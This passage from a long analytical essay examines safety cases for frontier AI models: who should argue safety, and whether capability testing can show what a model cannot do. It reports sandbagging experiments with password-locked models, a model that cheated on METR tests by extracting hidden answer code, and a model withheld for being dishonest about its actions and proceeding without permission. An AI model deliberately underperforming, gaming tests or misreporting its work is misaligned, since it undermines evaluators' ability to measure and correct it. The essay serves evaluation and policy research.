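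Most of these companies already publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set capability thresholds and say what the company will do when a model reaches one. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article from the AI Security Institute, that safety cases can help developers carry out the plans in their frameworks. To make a safety case, however, a developer would have to explain why the thresholds are in the right place and why a model below them is safe enough to release, as well as showing that it had followed its framework.

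The main difficulty is the wide scope of such a case. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every way people might use a widely available model, and accept that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead. A developer writing one for chemistry laboratories would need to know about staff logins, stock lists and supervisors. It would be writing much of York's system argument, and would need the laboratory firm's help.

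### The objections from York

Feakins and colleagues criticise this work in detail, starting with its justification. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't appeal to those industries' experience if they leave out the methods those industries use. This is a fair criticism of the justification, but an inability argument could still be sound even if those industries had never used one.

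Their more serious complaint is that AI researchers rely on tests of a finished model. This applies directly to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on the decision to deploy and say only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues propose an alternative in GSN with two example hazards, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument covers each hazard during development, during deployment and after deployment.

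Their example shows how a developer might reduce the weapons hazard. The model learns about such weapons from its original training data, which is too large for anyone to remove every relevant text, so the developer trains it with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then does so, and the developer records each step and the reasons for it.

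This is easier to follow than a page of test scores, but it does not show how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They have no such figure for weapons. Their top claim, that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", is not tied to a particular product or setting, such as a laboratory or hospital. So they do not dispute that a developer can write a case for its model, but they want the developer to start earlier and include more.

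Buhl and colleagues had already suggested part of this. They advise developers to sketch the argument during design and training and use it to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. They also advise developers to check after release that the safeguards work as well as predicted in the case, and to revise the case if, for example, someone discovers a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but find it brief.

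*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, defended safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. It came out before the York criticism, so it does not answer it. Feakins and colleagues credit the paper for discussing steps in development, but object to its suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture suit only less capable systems. They reply that a more dangerous model gives a company more reason to be well run. They are surely right that a careless company should worry a regulator more when its models are more capable. But good management is weak evidence that a particular model cannot help a poisoner, which may be why researchers hesitate to rely on it.

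The disagreement is about whether AI developers can predict what a model will be able to do from how they built it. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear before it is built. Buhl and colleagues point out that even developers lack a comparable understanding of how their models work. A developer that removes texts about nerve agents from the training data still has to test the finished model to find out whether it has learned the chemistry from other sources. A record of what the developer did in training would help a reviewer decide how far to trust the tests, and would show whether the developer had tried to prevent the problem or had only looked for it afterwards.

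#### Evidence without an argument

Feakins and colleagues also object to the other branch of the cyber template, which concerns novel attacks. Developers cannot write proxy tasks for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks with evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the safety case if it finds one, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues say that no argument connects this evidence to the claim.

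CAE allows such gaps where the connection is obvious, but here it isn't. A developer that watches for attacks and responds to them has not shown that its model is incapable of them. It would have to argue that it could detect and stop an attack before the damage became unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt this: harm could come faster than anyone could respond, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. This branch of the template is not an inability argument, because safety depends on what the developer does after release.

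Clymer and colleagues suggest finding gaps like this one by having independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that the risk case's original proponents meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history doesn't show that a risk case and a safety case would work badly together. A reviewer of the cyber template would have benefited from an opponent who pressed both of these doubts.

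### Practice in 2026

Since the York paper appeared, OpenAI has extended its safety reviews to cover training as well as release, partly because tests before release had missed problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI employees used a model designed for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This supports Feakins and colleagues' complaint about relying on a check at the end, though it also shows how much a developer can learn only from people using a model.

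In September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run that trains their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model behaviour that developers did not intend. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

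By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before its release to outsiders. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape their confinement. It had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully followed them, but is unsure they would be enough.

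The decision is relevant to Goemans and colleagues' doubt about commercial incentives, because OpenAI held back a product despite some loss to itself. However, withdrawing a model that thousands of firms already depended on would be much harder.

These developments offer the laboratory firm less than the term "safety case" suggests. OpenAI's guidelines for training deal largely with a model that misbehaves by itself, such as by escaping its training environment, and do not address a chemist who asks for a poison. The reviews that OpenAI describes are also internal, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, whereas a traditional safety case goes to an independent reader. An integrator that wanted to cite a claim would need to see at least the claim and its conditions.

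### When inability can no longer be claimed

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra and designated it Critical. A developer in this position cannot honestly complete the branch in the table above, because the model would fail at the level of the risk model or the proxy tasks. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards are sufficient or that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

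A developer can change its argument for one hazard without changing it for the others. A model might be very capable at cyberattacks but still unable to help a chemist make a nerve agent. The developer could then rely on safeguards for cyberattacks and on inability for nerve agents. The laboratory firm would need to know which kind of argument supported the claim about toxic agents, because it would have to meet quite different requirements under each.

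If the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability, the firm can add a stock list, rewrite the instructions or change its login page without affecting the argument, so long as the developer allowed for tools of that kind. The same changes may undermine a claim that rests on safeguards, because a filter tested on ordinary chat might miss a dangerous request that reaches the model in fragments, partly from the user and partly from a retrieved protocol. A claim based on safeguards also requires the developer to prevent anyone from copying the weights, so it can't publish them and still rely on the same case.

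Buhl and colleagues warn that researchers know much less about how to support the other arguments than about how to support inability arguments. By the time developers need those other arguments, models will be more dangerous, so a mistake will matter more. Experiments can partly establish how well safeguards work, but even excellent results would only let a developer claim that the model is safe while the safeguards are in place and working as tested.

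OpenAI's leaders have proposed a general requirement for a similar demonstration, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI's leaders favour setting the thresholds using perplexity and other tests, but leave open how to enforce the requirement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

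Perplexity has the advantage of not depending on anyone having listed the right dangerous capabilities in advance. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can explain how to make nerve agents. Two models could have the same score even if only one developer had removed the relevant chemistry from its training data. A perplexity threshold could determine when a developer must produce an argument, but the laboratory firm would still need to know what the developer had argued about chemistry and which safeguards the firm must not change.

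## The view that safety can only be argued for the deployed system

The York engineers and the researchers who want developers to write safety cases disagree about where an argument about the model belongs, but both think it is worth making. Other writers doubt that it can establish much, because they think "safe" describes a system in use. In their view, the firm that sells the laboratory assistant can argue that the assistant is safe, but a reviewer learns very little from a claim about the model inside it.

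### Why a model cannot tell good uses from bad

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They write mainly about misuse, and claim that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless without a specified context.

A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind a link, and someone can ask a model to write the email without showing it either one. A developer therefore couldn't reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

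Narayanan and Kapoor reason in the same way about biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Similarly, a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Better refusals would not solve this problem, even if developers eventually fix jailbreaks, because each request is acceptable on its own.

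Much of what a poisoner would ask the laboratory assistant is similarly innocent, such as how to keep moisture out of a reaction. A user can hide his purpose from a bare model by leaving things out. The integrator has an advantage over the developer here, because a user of the laboratory assistant can't so easily hide whose login he is using or whether the laboratory's protocols include anything like the procedure he wants.

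The argument is weaker where the purpose of a request is clear from the request itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and want developers to train models to refuse it. In a footnote, they discuss intimate images, a less clear case because a model has no way to check whether the person shown consented. They think it is worthwhile for developers to refuse all requests for such images, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify. A request for a complete nerve agent synthesis seems closer to the image case, because so few customers would miss it that a developer can refuse without knowing who is asking. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some protective measures make sense in the model and others in the system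 or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The argument also doesn't apply to a model that lacks the relevant ability, since such a model can't help a poisoner however well he disguises his purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor say that any model can be misused. That is surely true of some kind of misuse, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model can explain a particular synthesis.

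### What the word "safe" requires

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Every part of this definition is hard to apply to a model with no setting. The likelihood and severity of harm depend on who is exposed to it. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and what the alternatives are, and Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that judgement.

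He also interprets "use" broadly, to include the software and hardware connected to the AI, the physical surroundings, the people who work with it, and social conditions such as a shortage of staff. For example, a laboratory that buys the assistant because it cannot recruit a senior chemist also lacks the person most likely to notice that 83 millilitres of concentrated acid is too much.

Habli adds that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that the firms deploying these models often can't examine the model and its training data well enough to estimate how likely harm is.

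Narayanan and Kapoor want to move most of the effort against misuse away from the model, whereas Habli's account implies that integrators need more information about the model than they get. Habli's account is compatible with the BIG argument, because evidence about a model can support a conclusion about a system even if it can't support a conclusion about safety on its own.

Habli treats deliberate, malicious harm as a security event and unintended harm as a safety accident or incident. By that test, the toxic agent is a security matter and the wrong dilution is a safety matter. If an integrator gave the two matters to separate teams, it would have to make sure both teams examined the stock list.

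### Trusting the model as little as possible

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in assurance for critical systems such as flight controls, apply what they call the dependability perspective to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers who follow this perspective have to know how a system works, how it can fail and why it has the properties that safety requires. Nobody knows this about a large language model, so they treat the model as a component that may fail at any time and base their confidence on simpler parts around it.

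Aviation regulators already judge whole products. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it does this because hazards are in the environment, so engineers cannot identify them by looking at the software alone.

They also report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its specification. The accidents happened because the safety requirements did not cover the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. A developer who relies on testing a model could test for years and still not address the problem that aircraft makers got wrong, because setting adequate safety requirements takes knowledge of the application.

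Even people who argue about a model alone have to specify what they mean by "model". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is about Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found no system description showing whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind limited the case to internal deployment but did not detail which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. These omissions matter even in an inability argument because tools and memory can give a model abilities it lacks by itself.

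Bloomfield and Rushby would protect against a component they can't trust by adding a guard, a separate program that checks the component's behaviour while the system is running. A guard is most useful where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. It doesn't need to look inside the component, just as operators can tell whether a nuclear reactor is in a safe state from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. AI companies, by contrast, mostly respond to problems by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

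### The laboratory assistant with a small model module

Bloomfield and Rushby set out eight steps that engineers follow for a critical system. They say the application developer has to do the first five when the system contains a general-purpose model. The integrator might carry out the steps for the laboratory assistant as follows.

| Step | What the integrator might do |
|---|---|
| Describe the environment | List the laboratories, staff, supervisors, stock and locked cupboards |
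| State what the system must do | Require correct procedures and quantities for approved work |
| Analyse the hazards | Identify the wrong dilution, the toxic agent and others |
| Set safety requirements | Allow no procedure to reach a user unless every substance in it is on an approved list |
| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Ask whether someone could make a toxic agent entirely from approved substances |
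| Specify how the system will work | Have the model draft, a guard check, and a supervisor decide on exceptions |
| Verify the system | Inspect and test the guard, the calculator and the login |
| Write the assurance case | Argue that all of this is enough |

In such a case, the integrator can assume that the model will explain any synthesis to anyone who asks. The guard, the supervisor and the cupboards then have to keep the risk low on their own. The integrator needs no inability argument from the developer and no figures on refusals.

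The model module might shrink to a page or two. The integrator would still need to know which version of the model it was renting and to hear about updates in advance. It would also want evidence of sound development practices. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such general qualities in software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which engineers expect to be high but which does not make the aircraft safe. They leave open which other general claims about a model would be most useful to the people who build on it.

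The approach works very well for the dilution, because a calculator can check the figure. It works less well for the toxic agent, because a program that compares names with a list won't recognise dangerous chemistry described in ordinary sentences. The integrator could make the model write each procedure in a fixed form, with a registry number for every substance, and display only that. This would simplify the check, but chemists could no longer talk through an idea with the assistant, and those who make new compounds would constantly need a supervisor's approval.

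Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, acknowledge much of this difficulty. They place AI products on a scale that starts with systems such as self-driving cars, which contain plenty of conventional engineering. Products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model are further along, and checking their output will probably take more AI. General models with some prompts and the ability to act on a computer are at the far end, and engineers struggle even to specify a correct answer for them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that harm from these last products may come from what the system can do, such as give instructions for a biological weapon, rather than from any failure.

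Ignoring evidence about the model can also make the requirement for the guard stricter than necessary. Suppose the firm expects one serious attempt to obtain a toxic agent every ten years across all its customers, and will tolerate one success in a thousand years. If it assumes that the model always complies, the guard may miss at most one attempt in 100, since 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 successes a year. If the developer could show that the model stops nine attempts in ten, the guard could miss one in ten of the rest. But this holds only if the attempts that get past the model are no harder for the guard to catch, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that two components fail independently. An integrator that can't rule out a common cause of failure would be wise to build the guard that misses only one attempt in 100 anyway.

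### Misuse that bypasses the integrator

A well-designed assistant does not prevent misuse of its underlying model elsewhere. An employee whom the guard has blocked can ask the same model the same question through the developer's own chat service. If the developer has published the model's weights, or a thief has copied them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the guard. The poisoning could therefore happen even if the integrator's safety case were correct in every detail.

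Someone who argues only about deployed systems can answer part of this objection. The chat service is itself a deployed system and the developer is its integrator, so the developer would have to write a safety case for it. That case would look much like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for a model open to anyone with a free account. But this answer doesn't work for stolen or published weights, because whoever builds a system on them may be the poisoner.

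Integrators can also use this gap as an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. A firm can apply the same reasoning to its product and say that its assistant adds almost no risk if a poisoner can get the answer elsewhere, and every other firm that rents the model could say this at the same time.

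Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside models, at the places where attackers use the output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise call for research into protection outside the system and into ways for society to adapt and become more resilient.

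This argument is persuasive for phishing. The emails have to pass through mail servers that defenders control, one missed email usually does limited damage, and defenders have had a couple of decades to learn from their mistakes. The argument is less persuasive for poisoning. Chemical suppliers can stop many outsiders by checking who is buying their reagents, but a laboratory employee already has reagents, glassware and training, and may lack only the knowledge that the model supplies. Defenders also can't improve by trial and error if a single failure kills hundreds of people.

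Somebody would also have to organise and pay for these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for misuse. It is hard to see who would write a safety case for defences divided among chemical suppliers, the police and hospitals, so an integrator that relied on them would be making an assumption that nobody had examined.

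The reply also depends on testing models. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to warn others what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that built the most powerful attack it could might have to admit it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. The testers would need to bring out the most a model can do, as they would for an inability argument, but they would use the results to plan defences instead of to declare the model safe.

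Such warnings go out of date quickly. In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for software flaws. OpenAI has since designated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so applying that judgement to current models would require new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also hopeful about monitoring. An analyst who can review hundreds of queries from one account has a much easier task than a model that must judge each query as it arrives. But only the company that hosts the model can do this. If the weights are published or stolen, people can run copies on private computers where nobody can monitor them, and the only protections left are society's defences and the limits of the model itself. So even if only a deployed system can be called safe, someone still needs to find out what the model can do.

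### Where the three views part

The York engineers, the advocates of a developer's case and those who would argue only about deployed systems give different answers to five questions.

- Can testing show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or only that the testers did not find it?
- When does a capability lead to harm, given that a poisoner also needs a motive, skill and materials?
- How far can a safety case rely on safeguards, whether the developer builds them into the model or the integrator puts them around it?
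- Does a claim about a model remain true after an integrator has added its own instructions, documents and tools?
- Who can supply the evidence, when the developer knows the model and the integrator knows the laboratory?

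## Whether testing can show what a model cannot do

A developer who argues that its model cannot help a poisoner needs to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but a test only establishes a lower limit. Suppose testers ask the model behind the laboratory assistant to plan a harmless synthesis that is about as difficult as making the toxic agent. Success shows that the model can do it, but if the model fails, it may lack the knowledge or the testers may have asked badly.

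Testers can easily prompt a model badly without noticing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. They therefore distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative range of questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the missing ability itself. For example, it may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. One good prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but to show that it doesn't, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt.

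This definition leaves out whatever an attacker could add by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools. It therefore fits a laboratory employee who can only type questions into a finished product, but not a thief with a copy of the weights. The laboratory's protocols are an awkward case because they work rather like the dictionary. A model that could not plan a certain synthesis by itself might be able to if given the right protocol. A developer that claims inability has to state whether the claim covers a model given such documents.

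### Getting the most out of a model

Goemans and colleagues describe two ways a test can understate a model's ability. The testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Most elicitation is meant to address the first problem.

Testers usually begin by changing the prompt. They reword the task, show the model worked examples or ask it to reason step by step. This takes little effort, but the results are erratic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses, and found that apparently irrelevant text could raise a model's scores. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the testers could not use results from one model to choose prompts for another.

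The testers then add tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold or harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages what it remembers between steps. The choice of harness can greatly affect the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the model's scores with two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. In the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model to preserve its reasoning between requests and condense long histories, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per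 cent with the second. The best result with the second harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best result with the standard one.

Some journalists compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7 against 7.8. ARC Prize is right to keep the harness constant when it compares models, but an inability argument needs the highest score. A tester with only the standard harness would not have known that a higher score was possible. The second harness helps mainly with memory over many moves, so it may make less difference on a chemistry question that needs a single answer. It could make just as much difference for a model that plans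 a synthesis in stages, checks each stage and revises the plan.

Test results also depend on how much computing testers allow for each attempt. In one set of cyber tests, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the limit is meant to keep results comparable over time, and AISI accepts that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A developer who cited results from the smaller tests as evidence that a model cannot do something would be using them for a purpose AISI did not design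 them for.

Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task done well is usually the most powerful step. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to practise on a separate group of tasks, called a development set, and to watch public leaderboards for new techniques. Leaderboards cover only published techniques, and some attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret.

Goemans and colleagues propose stricter pass marks to allow for what testers miss, but they don't say how much stricter. The Astra results suggest that a margin of a few percentage points would be too small, because changing the harness alone added 37 points to the best score and about 80 points to the score at low effort. Clymer and colleagues propose a more convincing margin, in which the model must fail even much easier versions of the task.

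That margin isn't available for a model that no longer fails. In AISI's small cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. The tasks can't establish any upper limit for that model, however carefully AISI runs them.

### What a run of failures is worth

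Even with the best prompt and harness, a model may succeed only some of the time, so testers have to repeat the task. Suppose they make *n* independent attempts and the model fails every one. The highest success rate *p* that they cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten attempts, *p* is about 26 per cent. If the true success rate were higher than that, ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. For 100 attempts, *p* is about 3 per cent. When the number of attempts is large, *p* is roughly three divided by that number.

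These limits are for a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 tries if the true success rate equals the limit.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
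| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

A rate near the upper limit is possible, though most models that fail 100 times will have a lower one. Even so, ten attempts are too few to detect a rare but serious failure. A model that gave useful help once in 200 attempts would give none in ten attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

How much the last column matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a poisoner with 100 different procedures may not know which of them, if any, is correct.

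The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and alike. A model that fails a chemistry problem once is likely to fail it again for the same reason, so 100 attempts, ten at each of ten problems, might provide only a little more information than one attempt at each.

Above all, the limits apply only to the elicitation that the testers tried. Ten thousand failures with a poor harness would show that the model rarely succeeds with that harness, but would put no limit on its success rate with a better one. More attempts reduce statistical uncertainty, but reducing uncertainty about elicitation takes a different kind of evidence.

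### Experiments with abilities that researchers have hidden

Testers normally can't check whether they have found everything a model can do, so researchers make models with hidden abilities and see whether a given method recovers them.

Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. Testing a model with the password shows how well it can really do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password, mainly on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions.

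Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance when the model had to write a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when each kind had its own password. Training only on a subject where no performance had been hidden was much less effective.

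When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance rose above that model's level but often stayed well below the level the password would have unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. For explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not learn to imitate them well. Goemans and colleagues list this possibility as a defeater for their template.

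Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's answers, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the model's first answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the first answers were so bad that there was little success to reward.

For the toxic agent, a developer would want specialists to write good demonstrations of closely related but harmless work. This approach is least reliable when the model knows more than the specialists, because nobody can show it a better answer.

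#### A contest between hiders and testers

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the problem harder by not telling the testers which models had hidden abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to identify the two that underperformed.

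At first, the testers could not train the models. They had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that underperformed. One of the honest models was small and weak, and the other team had padded it to look larger. The testers were more than 90 per cent confident that it was hiding something, largely because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

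The method that came closest used probes, simple classifiers that the testers trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, so the testers didn't trust them enough to change their verdict.

The testers then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so much that they recognised it was underperforming, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before they could try the method on the test where Oak, the other such model, underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training had taught the model something as well as uncovering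 what it already knew.

This training method is unreliable for catching a model that hides its abilities, because some honest models improved too. One gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions. This matters much less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, not whether it was holding back. If training raises an honest model above its previous best, the developer learns what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

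A more serious problem for inability arguments is that the testers trained the models on the same tests where they might be underperforming. Training on other tests worked against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not reliably against a model that underperformed selectively. A developer who tests for help with chemical weapons will use harmless proxy tasks. If a model underperformed only on real chemical weapons tasks, even excellent elicitation on the proxies might not reveal it.

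Taylor and colleagues also caution that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms of its own accord. Both of their underperforming models were made from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike many dangerous tasks. Two models is also a very small sample. Even if a method recovers the hidden ability in both, the formula above still allows a failure rate of up to 78 per cent.

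Later work gives some support to the caution about password-locked models. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that knowledge is easy to elicit from such models, and that a model they built to resist elicitation did so substantially better while keeping its knowledge. They do not claim that it would withstand every method. Still, success on the easier models doesn't prove that a developer's testers would succeed on a more resistant one.

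Other researchers are looking for better elicitation methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes an approach that works on the model's internal components and doesn't require the password. This condition is sensible because an evaluator who knew the password wouldn't need to elicit the capability.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the most capable models of the time were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately, and that deliberate underperformance mattered less for misuse by people than for models acting on their own. That judgement needs revisiting because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. This doesn't show that the model held back,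 but a model has to recognise a test before it can selectively underperform on it.

### A score that depended on how the testers marked cheating

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

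| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Marking a cheat as a failure is fair if the aim is to measure how often the model does the task as asked. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed the task without cheating if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting the cheat as a success probably overstates ability at the original task, although finding a flaw in the test environment is itself a skill that would concern anyone writing a cyber safety case.

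Discarding the attempts seems the most honest choice for an inability argument, but it leaves almost no upper limit, because the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A shortage of long tasks added to the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to last 16 hours or more.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to reach a judgement when a measurement fails, and a safety case could include it. But the safety case should present it as a forecast about a model that resembles its predecessors, because the tests did not establish a limit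 on its capabilities.

Forecasts of this kind have recently been too low in the neighbouring field of cyber capabilities. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Goemans and colleagues suggest using trends within a family of models as evidence against sudden jumps in ability, but that evidence is weaker when the trend has just changed twice.

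### A failure in April and a success in May

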